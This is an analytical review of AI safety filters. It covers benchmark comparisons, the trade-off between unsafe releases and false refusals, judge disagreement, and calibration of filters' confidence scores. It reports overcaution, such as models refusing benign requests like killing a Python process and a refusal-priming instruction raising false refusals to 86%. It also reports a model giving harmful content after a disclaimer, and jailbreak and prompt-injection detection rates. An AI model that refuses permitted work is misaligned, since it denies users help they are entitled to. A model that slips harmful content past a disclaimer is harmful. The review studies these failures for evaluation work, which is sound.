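Like PolyGuard's rate on risky queries, the jailbreak false-positive rates can't be used to estimate false positives in ordinary traffic. They are measured on harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, which few ordinary users would send. In one of the datasets, all 836 benign prompts are disguised versions of the same sentence.

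Results differed again for prompt injections, texts written to override a model's instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best general model caught 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to general models, because they were told to judge whether the text was harmful, and many injections contain harmless requests.

### What a joint report should contain

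Readers whose priorities are unknown need more than four averages. The list below largely follows the record proposed in *Reporting Cost, Latency, and Failure Together*, but adds intervals and threshold curves.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Every request sent, with failures sorted by cause |
| Error rates | Unsafe release and false refusal rates, with counts, denominators and intervals |
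| Thresholds | Both error rates at many settings, as a curve |
| Latency | Median and high percentiles, with successes and failures apart |
| Cost | The total, the cost per attempt and per acceptable completion, and what the total includes |
| Review | The share of requests sent to a person, the rule that sends them and the time each takes |
| Conditions | Model and filter versions, test dates, instructions, hardware and the grading method |

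Missing grades can mislead as much as missing answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge one weak model's answers to harmful prompts, it graded only 72.8% of them, and the failures were often refusals. If the answers it refused to grade were the worst, leaving them out would make the weak model look safer than it is.

BELLS-O does well on the first two items. It counts every response that lacks a verdict and gives the reason. It is weaker on thresholds, because it tests most filters at a single setting. For example, Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate on jailbreaks applies to its default policy. A buyer can't tell from that figure whether another policy would produce far fewer false alarms with only slightly less detection.

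Its mean latencies can also hide large differences between datasets. PIGuard averaged 0.21 seconds across six datasets, but it took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of them and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which has long prompts. Hardly any user would wait close to 0.21 seconds.

Dates matter because providers change their systems without telling anyone. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on benign requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points although its version name stayed the same. Findings change between versions of a study too. In a conference abstract covering 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues reported that dedicated filters were about ten times cheaper on harmful requests and answers. In the current version, which covers 33 systems, they drop that claim and say that cost depends more on how a buyer runs the system.

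Official guidance on such reports is still at an early stage. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. The draft describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and NIST wants it to be useful to people who buy AI systems as well as those who test them. In separate work on statistical uncertainty, NIST analysed results from 22 language models and concluded that its method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

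The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network, excludes both refusal testing and the interpretation of results, so it will give little help to evaluators who want to compare unsafe releases with false refusals.

### How many systems survive

Marking the dominated systems is useful only if it rules out many of them. Each added measure makes this less likely, because a system that scores best on just one measure is not dominated. We can calculate how many systems would remain if the results were pure chance.

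Suppose n systems have random, independent ranks on d measures, with no ties. Let E(n, d) be the average number of systems that no other system dominates.

- With one measure only the winner survives, so E(n, 1) = 1.
- With more measures, line the systems up from best to worst on the first one. Only the systems ahead of the kth system can dominate it.
- The kth system survives if none of those ahead beats it on all the remaining d − 1 measures. In other words, it has to be on the frontier of the first k systems for those measures.
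- That frontier has E(k, d − 1) members on average, and each of the k systems is equally likely to be one of them. The kth system therefore survives with probability E(k, d − 1)/k.
- Adding up these probabilities for every k from 1 to n gives E(n, d) = Σ E(k, d − 1)/k.

For 33 systems and two measures, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/33, or about 4.1. Putting the two-measure results back into the formula gives 9.2 for three measures, and repeating the step gives 15.1 for four. With four measures, then, nearly half of the systems would be on the frontier even if all their results were random. A fifth measure, such as answer quality, would raise the number to about 21.

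The last column of the next table applies the definition of dominance to BELLS-O's published figures for the 22 systems that have all four measures on harmful requests. Costs are for processing one request at a time.

| Measures | 33 random systems | 22 random systems | 22 systems in BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| + false-positive rate | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| + latency | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5 |
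| + price | 15.1 | 11.7 | 13 |

Qwen3Guard 8B dominates all the other systems on the two error rates. When latency and price are counted as well, 13 of the 22 systems are not dominated by any other, slightly more than would be expected if the measures were independent. Real measures aren't independent, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Fewer systems remain undominated if fast systems also tend to be cheap, and more do if accurate systems tend to be slow.

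One of the 13 is gpt-oss-20b, even though it was the slowest of the 22 systems and gave no verdict on about a fifth of the requests. It is on the frontier because every cheaper system either has a higher false-positive rate or catches far less, and its maker could truthfully advertise that position.

### Noise near the frontier

Measurement error tends to add systems to the frontier. Suppose one system is truly better than another on four measures, and each test independently ranks them correctly 90% of the time. The better system will appear better on all four in 0.9^4, or 66%, of evaluations. In the other 34%, the worse system will appear better on at least one measure, so it will look like a reasonable choice for some users.

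ThinkGuard, another dedicated filter, may be an example of this. It caught 86.8% of harmful requests, eight points fewer than Qwen3Guard, and both had a false-positive rate of zero. Qwen3Guard doesn't dominate it because ThinkGuard was a hundredth of a second faster and cost slightly less. Waibl and colleagues also timed ThinkGuard with a shorter output limit than when they measured its detection rate. When run in batches, ThinkGuard was slower and more expensive than Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard would dominate it.

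Intervals help, but comparing them by eye is a crude test when two systems saw the same prompts. Waibl and colleagues look only at the prompts on which the two systems disagree. Qwen3Guard caught 29 harmful requests that the filter Granite Guardian missed, and Granite Guardian caught 9 that Qwen3Guard missed. If the two were equally good, the 38 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. That is convincing for a single comparison, but 24 systems form 276 pairs, so a few such splits could appear even if no real differences existed. After correction for all 276 comparisons, the gap would not be significant.

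A simple remedy is to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter. If a buyer ignores latency differences below 0.05 seconds, the number of systems that survive a comparison on error rates and latency falls from five to two, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma is very fast but misses four-fifths of harmful requests.

### Choosing the axes

An evaluator who declines to rank systems still chooses what to measure, and that choice can determine the result as much as a set of weights would. If BELLS-O left out false positives, Lakera Guard would dominate all 14 general models on jailbreaks, since it catches more of them, answers faster and costs nothing on its free tier. Measuring false positives shows that it also flags four in five harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

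Adding a measure can put a weak system on the frontier. GPT-5.2 is dominated on harmful requests, but its maker could ask for a separate column on cyberattacks. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of cyberattack prompts on average, against 99.0% for both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3Guard. With that column, it would join the frontier because of a difference of less than one prompt in a hundred.

Scoring rules can also change which systems are dominated. Grok 4.1 Fast dominates Claude Sonnet 4.6 on jailbreaks, with more detections, slightly fewer false positives, a third of the latency and about a thirteenth of the price. But some of Claude's false positives are cases in which Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped the response before Claude gave a label. Waibl and colleagues count these stops as "harmful" verdicts, following Anthropic's documentation. Excluding them would have lowered Claude's false-positive rate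 from 14.4% to 3.5%, the lowest of all 19 systems, so no other system could have dominated it. Counting the stops seems right for a buyer, whose harmless request is blocked either way, but the choice is easy to overlook on a chart.

Results also depend on the instruction given to general models. In a preliminary test with the one-line instruction that BELLS-O uses, GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of requests correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% correctly. With a longer instruction, GPT-5.2 fell to 86.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 84.5%. The main results use only the one-line instruction.

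Publishing everything reduces these problems, since readers can drop a column or recount the stops themselves. This works only if the evaluator releases the underlying counts. Fixing the list of measures before testing also helps, because nobody can then add a column after seeing which system it would favor.

### Applying floors and prices afterwards

The more practical complaint is that few buyers can use so much information. BELLS-O reports 264 detection rates for harmful requests alone, one for each of 24 systems in each of 11 categories. A buyer who wanted a yes or no from AILuminate will not read them, and still wouldn't know which system to buy after seeing a frontier with 13 on it.

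Supporters reply that each buyer can apply their own floor or set of prices to the published table, but nobody can recover the table from a grade. Only three of the 13 systems catch at least 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of at most 1%: Qwen3Guard 8B, gpt-oss-120b and PolyGuard-Qwen. A buyer who also needs answers within a quarter of a second would rule out gpt-oss-120b.

Prices narrow the choice even more. Take the earlier figures of $250 for an unsafe release, $1 for a false refusal and a base rate of 1%, and assume that the model answers every harmful request the filter misses. The errors and running costs then come to:

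| System | Expected cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | $128 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $166 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | $181 |
| Ministral 3B | $194 |
| Lakera Guard | $461 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | $2,043 |

Running costs add little to these totals, because even the most expensive of the 22 systems costs less than a dollar per 1,000 requests. Yet eight of the 13 systems on the frontier are there only because of their price. Qwen3Guard has the lowest measured rates of both kinds of error, so it has the lowest error cost whatever prices the buyer chooses. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b is less certain than it looks in the table, because their detection rates don't differ significantly.

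This reply seems right for buyers who bear the consequences of their choice, but weaker when other people bear them. A company that loses nothing from unsafe releases could pick OpenAI's free omni-moderation filter, which misses about a quarter of harmful requests, and save 13 cents per 1,000 requests compared with Qwen3Guard. The published table would show that choice as undominated. A regulator could rule it out by setting a minimum detection rate, and would need the same table to see which filters could meet that rate and what they cost.

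## Whether safety has to be paid for in false refusals

A regulator who sets a minimum detection rate will want to know how many more legitimate requests filters will refuse as a result. If safer systems don't always refuse more legitimate requests, buyers can reasonably ask for both safety and few false refusals. Several recent studies have measured how the two are related across many models, and their results range from a very strong trade-off to none.

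Two older benchmarks made the question measurable. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. One of the safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2's refusal to help kill "any living being, including a Python process". *OR-Bench* (2024) used a much larger set of automatically generated prompts and found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts.

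### What the recent studies found

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) also found a strong trade-off. They had a language model write new prompts, which the tested models were unlikely to have seen in training, and kept 1,768 harmful prompts and 684 benign questions close to the boundary. Models that handled more of the harmful prompts safely also refused more of the benign ones. The rank correlation was 0.836, though the published results for all 24 models give about 0.77. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models, for example, responded safely to 98–99% of the harmful prompts but refused 16–21% of the benign ones.

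Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models on four existing prompt sets and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between false refusals and harmful answers. Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures on OR-Bench, with 0.80% false refusals and 0.16% harmful answers. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still answered 11.70% of toxic ones harmfully.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found a trade-off within two model families but no clear trade-off across all the models they tested. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. To measure false refusals, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite every instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. Across all 72 models, the correlation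 between violations and false refusals was −0.099, which could easily be chance. It was −0.893 among the seven Claude models and −0.821 among the seven Gemini models.

The table puts the results on the same scale, so a negative number means that models with fewer harmful answers had more false refusals.

| Study | Models | Correlation of harmful answers with false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Deniz and colleagues | Up to 24, mixed | −0.84 |
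| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21, mixed | −0.03 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72, mixed | −0.10 |
| The same study | 7 Claude models | −0.89 |
| The same study | 7 Gemini models | −0.82 |

The family results are less certain than they look. Seven models is a very small sample, and a rough 95% interval for the Claude figure runs from about −0.4 to −0.98. Nakao and Takemoto also chose these two families after noticing that some models in them refused unusually often, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on other data.

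### Strictness and ability

Changing a single system's refusal threshold reduces either unsafe releases or false refusals and increases the other. But systems also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, and a system that does this better can make fewer errors of both kinds. A comparison of different systems therefore reflects both their thresholds and their ability to make this distinction.

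In an invented example, three developers each offer a strict, a medium and a loose version of their system. Each system gives requests a risk score, and the scores of harmful and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The averages are 2 standard deviations apart for the weak developer, 3 for the middling one and 4 for the strong one. The medium version puts its refusal threshold halfway between the averages, the strict version puts it half a standard deviation lower, and the loose version half a standard deviation higher. Each cell of the table gives false refusals first and unsafe releases second.

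| Developer | Strict | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 31% / 7% | 16% / 16% | 7% / 31% |
| Middling | 16% / 2% | 7% / 7% | 2% / 16% |
| Strong | 7% / 0.6% | 2% / 2% | 0.6% / 7% |

The rank correlation between unsafe release and false refusal depends on which systems are tested. It is −1, a perfect trade-off, across a single developer's versions, and exactly zero across all nine systems. Across only the medium versions it is +1, because the weak developer does worse on both measures. All three results are correct, and all are consistent with each developer having to trade one error for the other.

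We can work out when each result will appear:

- Let h be half the distance between the two averages, which measures ability. Let s be how far the developer has moved the threshold from the midpoint towards refusing more, which measures strictness.
- On the scale of the bell curves, the false refusal rate depends on s − h and the unsafe release rate on −s − h. Greater ability lowers both, while greater strictness raises the first and lowers the second.
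- If ability and strictness vary independently, the covariance of the two quantities is Var(h) − Var(s), and each has a variance of Var(h) + Var(s).
- The correlation is therefore (Var(h) − Var(s)) ÷ (Var(h) + Var(s)).

The trade-off is strong when models differ mainly in strictness, and the correlation is near zero when they differ about equally in strictness and ability. As a rough interpretation, a correlation of −0.84 means that strictness accounts for about 92% of the variation, and one of −0.10 means that it accounts for 55%. This fits the robotics study, whose models range from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters and were released over more than two years. Newer models in that study tended to commit fewer violations, as did larger open models. Models from one family probably differ less in ability, so their differences in strictness are easier to see.

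Real scores won't follow neat bell curves, and better developers may also choose different thresholds. But the sketch shows why a buyer can't use a correlation across products to predict what will happen if they tighten the filter they already have. To predict that, they need both error rates at several settings of the same system.

### How much room a strong correlation leaves

Even in SSP-Bench, models with similar safety can have very different false refusal rates. The open model gpt-oss-120b was safe on 99.4% of harmful prompts and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 99.3%, but gpt-oss-120b refused 12.7% of benign questions and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 32.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe on 93.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 68.0% for GPT-4o, and also refused slightly fewer benign questions.

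Seven of the 24 models are on the frontier for these two measures, and a buyer choosing among them faces a trade-off. Google's Gemma 3 4B was safe on 91.4% of harmful prompts and refused only 0.4% of benign questions. Moving from it to gpt-oss-120b gains 8 points of safety but adds about 12 points of false refusals. Each of the other 17 models is dominated by at least one other model, so a buyer using one of them may be able to switch to a safer model without more false refusals. The replacement could be worse at everything else, though. Gemma 3 1B, for example, is on the frontier but got more than half of the benchmark's factual questions wrong.

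The balance also differs by topic. Deniz and colleagues found that models refused 16.3% of benign questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. On harmful prompts, the models failed least often on hate (about 8%) and most often on cyber threats (about 22%). Developers therefore seem to have made models strict about hate and fairly lenient about hacking. Al Hasan and Biswas saw something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

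A developer who is strict on one topic and loose on another might be able to reduce both total unsafe releases and total false refusals by moving the two thresholds closer together. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how serious the errors in each topic are.

### Refusing more without becoming safer

A safeguard can also increase false refusals while adding little or no safety. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports an extreme case from its main tests, which used seven safeguards with Vicuna-7B, a small and old model. One safeguard, an added instruction that primed the model to refuse, blocked none of the harmful requests but raised the refusal rate on 400 benign OR-Bench prompts to 86%, from 16% without any safeguard.

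The full set of seven refused 398 of the 400. On another set of 100 benign prompts, the seven safeguards had false refusal rates between 8% and 39% when used alone, and 60 prompts were refused by at least one of them. With all seven together, the system refused 83, including 23 that it had answered under every safeguard separately. Some of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer instead of blocking requests, so each can affect what the others do. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not have predicted these 23 refusals, so false refusals need to be measured on the assembled system.

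Nakao and Takemoto got a similar result when they gave the 17 models with the most violations a short reminder to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The false refusal rate changed little for most models, but for MedGemma 4B, a medical model, it rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. An instruction like this can make a model refuse more often without helping it recognise which requests are harmful.

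Extra strictness also adds no safety once a model already refuses everything it should, as Claude Opus 4.7 does in RefusalBench. The invented systems' scores follow bell curves with long tails, so a stricter threshold always catches a little more. A real test has a fixed number of harmful prompts, so once a model refuses them all, any additional refusals are false.

### The choice of prompts

The correlation in the 21-model audit depends heavily on which prompts and models it includes. Al Hasan and Biswas publish separate error rates for each set of prompts, in a table that lists 22 models. Correlations calculated from that table differ even in sign:

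| Prompt set | All 22 models | Without Airavata |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | −0.02 | −0.38 |
| ToxiGen | 0.72 | 0.44 |

A single model therefore obscures a moderate trade-off on OR-Bench, although a correlation of −0.38 among 21 models could be due to chance. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups, the models that refused benign prompts more often also gave harmful answers more often. The weaker models seem to do badly on both measures there, like the medium versions in the invented example.

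Airavata also shows that a false refusal rate can mean little unless the reader knows which prompts were used. It refused 50.0% of benign prompts in ToxiGen and 40.7% in OR-Bench, but only 1.6% in XSTest. Deniz and colleagues likewise found that XSTest ranked models differently from their own benign questions, while the OR-Bench ranking was fairly close.

SSP-Bench may exaggerate the trade-off because its software favours prompts on which models disagree. This makes sense for a ranking, since a question that every model answers can't help to rank them. But it leaves many questions close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small difference in strictness changes the outcome. Most ordinary requests are nowhere near that boundary. The 684 questions may be a fair test for a security researcher or a historian of genocide, but they will greatly overstate how often a typical user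 is refused.

Pairing each harmful prompt with a benign one makes it harder for a model to do well by reacting to the topic alone. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, do this for 1,235 prompts about national security and public safety. Each benign prompt has similar keywords but an innocent purpose. They report a trade-off between safety and false refusals.

Filters' results also depend on the test. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 filters on requests, models' written reasoning and final answers. Some filters mostly blocked safe text, and others mostly missed unsafe text. The larger PolyGuard did fairly well at screening requests, missing 9.6% of unsafe ones and blocking 9.1% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma filters were among those that blocked far too much. In BELLS-O, however, ShieldGemma 2B flagged no benign requests and missed four-fifths of the harmful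 ones. The two tests used different prompts and may also have used different cutoffs to turn ShieldGemma's output into a verdict. Neither result alone shows whether the filter is too strict or too loose.

### The choice of judge

Refusals are much easier for judges to recognise than harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, label every response. Across models and prompt sets, the false refusal rates from the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, the Llama judge labelled answers to 0.11% of prompts as harmful, while the Qwen judge labelled answers to 1.12% as harmful.

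Judging errors like these can hide a trade-off. If the errors are random, the observed correlation between two measures can't be stronger than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, here √(0.990 × 0.356), or about 0.59. Even a perfect trade-off would then appear as a correlation of roughly −0.6. The errors probably aren't random, because the judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help, which some models give more often than others. Still, the judges' errors are another reason not to treat the correlation of −0.032 as proof that the two measures are unrelated.

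A human check does not settle which judge was better. One of the researchers inspected 50 cases described as disagreements, and matched the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These figures add up to 88, but they could add up to at most 50 if the judges had disagreed on every case.

Deniz and colleagues also compared two judges, which rated an average of 75% and 96% of responses to harmful prompts as safe. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order, and a rank correlation depends only on that order. But a buyer who required 90% of responses to be safe would accept a very different set of models depending on the judge. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemma 3 27B is safe on 85.5% of prompts in the main results but on 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although both figures supposedly come from the same judge. The model refused almost no benign questions, so the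 lower figure would make the trade-off between safety and false refusals look stronger.

### Classifiers that improve both error rates

To reduce unsafe releases without increasing false refusals, or the reverse, a developer needs a system that is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. This shifts the whole curve of possible error rates instead of moving the system along it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is a well-known attempt. The company wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. It then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. An early version resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic reported these results for the improved version:

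- The success rate of artificially generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.
- Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.
- Computing cost rose by 23.7%.

An increase of 0.38 points means 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests. If 100 of those requests were jailbreaks like the ones in the test, the classifiers would prevent about 82 unsafe releases, or roughly two for each extra refusal. If only one were a jailbreak, there would be about 47 extra refusals for each unsafe release prevented. That is still far fewer than with the invented Systems A and B, where choosing A over B adds about 1,800 false refusals per release prevented when harmful requests make up 0.1% of traffic.

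As with Fable 5's fallbacks, the rate may be much higher than average for chemists and others who work on sensitive subjects. The classifiers also require more computing in exchange for fewer refusals.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces both false refusals and compute. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic and used 40 times less compute than its baseline classifier for whole exchanges. The 23.7% increase reported in 2025 was measured against a different baseline.

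Reading the whole exchange probably helps because it lets a classifier separate cases that look identical when it sees only the question or only the answer. A harmless-looking answer can be dangerous in light of the question, and an alarming question can get a harmless answer. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that poor discrimination caused many of the earlier filters' errors. Fable 5's rewritten biology classifier may be another such improvement, although Anthropic changed the definition of harmful at the same time.

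### Safe completions

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes another approach, used in GPT-5, which trains the model on the safety of its answer rather than on whether the request is acceptable. A model trained to refuse must either answer fully or decline, and both are poor options when a question has good and bad uses. The GPT-5 training penalises unsafe answers, more heavily when they are more dangerous, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful. The model can therefore explain general principles and leave out details that would help someone cause harm.

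OpenAI reported that this made models safer and more helpful, especially on questions with both good and bad uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The SSP-Bench results are consistent with this. GPT-5 mini, from the first generation trained this way, was safe on 96.9% of harmful prompts and refused 7.2% of benign questions, compared with 68.0% and 3.9% for GPT-4o. Safety was about 29 points higher and false refusals about 3 points higher, though OpenAI changed many other things between the two models.

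Part of the gain may come from how evaluators count refusals. A virologist who asks for a protocol and gets a general explanation hasn't been refused, but may not have a useful answer. If an evaluator counts only outright refusals, giving such answers instead of refusing lowers the false refusal rate whether or not the virologist can do the work. The evaluator would need to check whether the partial answer meets the user's need, and count it as a quality failure if it doesn't.

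Partial answers also make harm harder to judge. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B sometimes opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, which a careless judge could mistake for a safe completion. Judges already disagree most about partial answers, so a developer who replaces refusals with them will need better judges to show that the system is still safe.

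### Requests that no filter can separate

Better training can remove mistakes such as refusing to kill a Python process, because nothing about that request is dangerous. It can't remove every false refusal, though. Suppose 1,000 researchers and one attacker send the same question about a pathogen. A filter that sees only the text must treat all 1,001 requests alike, so however capable it is, it must either answer the attacker or refuse the researchers.

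A developer can get around this by using information from outside the text, such as who the user is, as Anthropic does when it limits Mythos 5 to selected partners. Such checks prevent some false refusals, but they add paperwork and exclude researchers who can't prove their credentials. Safe completions can also help, but only if the researchers can use an answer that leaves out what the attacker needs. Where both need the same detail, the developer still has to decide how many researchers to refuse in order to stop one attacker.

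## Whether confidence scores can be trusted to set the threshold

Once a developer has decided how many researchers to refuse in order to stop one attacker, the filter has to apply that decision to every request. Safety floors, prices and escalation rules all do this with a threshold on the filter's risk score. The buyer who valued one unsafe release at 178 false refusals needed a threshold of 0.56%. That threshold works as intended only if about 0.56% of the outputs with that score are harmful.

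### Ranking and calibration

A useful score ranks harmful outputs above harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it (AUROC) is the usual measure of this ranking. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but makes a calibrated filter miscalibrated.

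A score can also be calibrated but useless for setting a threshold. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a program that gives every output a 1% score is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the opposite combination in mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly posed. The model solved 9 of the other 87.

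| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solutions expected | Solutions found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 22.1 | 2 | 20.1 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 11.8 | 1 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 12.3 | 3 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 6.6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 87 | 61.7% | 53.7 | 9 | 44.7 |

The table contains everything needed for the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the cases into bands by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each band, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

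- ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |average score − actual frequency|

Here that comes to 44.7 ÷ 87, or 0.513. A calibrated model would have an ECE near zero.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It doesn't require grouping forecasts into bands. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 if the model solves the problem and 0.64 if it doesn't. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got with a constant forecast of 50%.

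However, its AUROC was 0.714, so the order of its forecasts was informative. The 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance included 4 of the 9 it solved. The AUROC is a rough figure because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems. A mathematician could still reasonably use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve.

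The Brier score mixes calibration with ability, because a model that is always right and always certain gets a perfect zero. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105 despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, so the volunteer must have been better at judging which answers were doubtful. They conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but the two models' tie to three decimal places is weak evidence for that. More worryingly, five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

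### Correcting overconfidence

Overconfidence can be easy to reduce. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general models and four dedicated filters on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of all a model's scores by one number, the temperature, fitted to labelled examples. Llama 3.1 8B needed a temperature of about 9, which turns a score of 99.9% into 68%. The correction reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any verdict or how each model's verdicts ranked by confidence.

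But changing the temperature can't adjust for a different base rate, because a score of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature. Suppose a filter is calibrated on a test in which half the items are harmful, but only 1% of real requests are. The odds of harm are 99 times lower in use, so an item that scores 50% has only a 1% chance of being harmful. To withhold every item with more than a 0.56% chance of being harmful, the buyer would have to set the threshold at about 36% on the test's scale. Setting it at 0.56% would cause many false refusals.

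### Errors near the threshold

Confidence scores with a low average error can still lead to bad decisions if the errors fall near the threshold. Suppose a filter gives 1,000 of 10,000 outputs a 0.5% probability of harm, just below the 0.56% threshold, but 2% of them are harmful. The filter releases all 1,000, including 20 harmful outputs instead of the expected 5. The risk in this group is 3.6 times the limit the buyer chose (2 ÷ 0.56). If one unsafe release is as bad as 178 false refusals, releasing the group does as much damage as 3,560 false refusals, while withholding it would have caused 980.

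This mistake hardly changes the averages. It affects a tenth of the outputs by 1.5 percentage points each, so it adds 0.0015 to the ECE and about 0.00002 to the Brier score. An evaluator who saw an ECE of 0.0015 would judge the filter excellent.

Checking the scores near such a low threshold takes a lot of labelled data. If an evaluator labels 1,000 outputs that score 0.5% and finds 5 harmful ones, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the evaluator still can't tell whether the filter should release outputs with that score.

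In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found a more extreme case in prompt-injection detectors. One test mixed 60 documents containing harmful instructions with 778 clean ones. One of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detectors had an ECE of only 0.06 on the whole set, but its scores on the attacks alone averaged 0.91 below the correct value of 1. Attacks made up 7% of the set, so even a detector that scored every document zero would have an ECE of just 0.07.

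The figure of 0.91 mainly shows that the detector failed to recognise these attacks, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. A detector that scored every document at 7% would be perfectly calibrated on this set, yet its scores on the attacks would be 0.93 away from 1. But the detector's scores also showed no sign of uncertainty. Across the three detectors Biswas tested, the attacks they missed had average scores of about 1% or less, so a rule that escalates uncertain cases would have sent hardly any of them to a reviewer.

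Some filters give nearly all their outputs one of two scores, which leaves few usable thresholds. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it can't separate outputs that have the same score.

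### Answering only the surest cases

A confidence score that is too inaccurate to set an exact threshold may still show which cases a system should hand over. In selective answering, the system decides the cases it is most confident about and hands over the rest to a person or another model. Coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. At 100% coverage, the risk is the ordinary error rate. As coverage decreases, the risk falls quickly if the score is good at identifying errors and stays flat if the score is useless. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

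Hu measured the error rates of general models on all items and on the half about which each was most confident.

| Model | ECE | Harmful items missed | Error on all items | Error on the surest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
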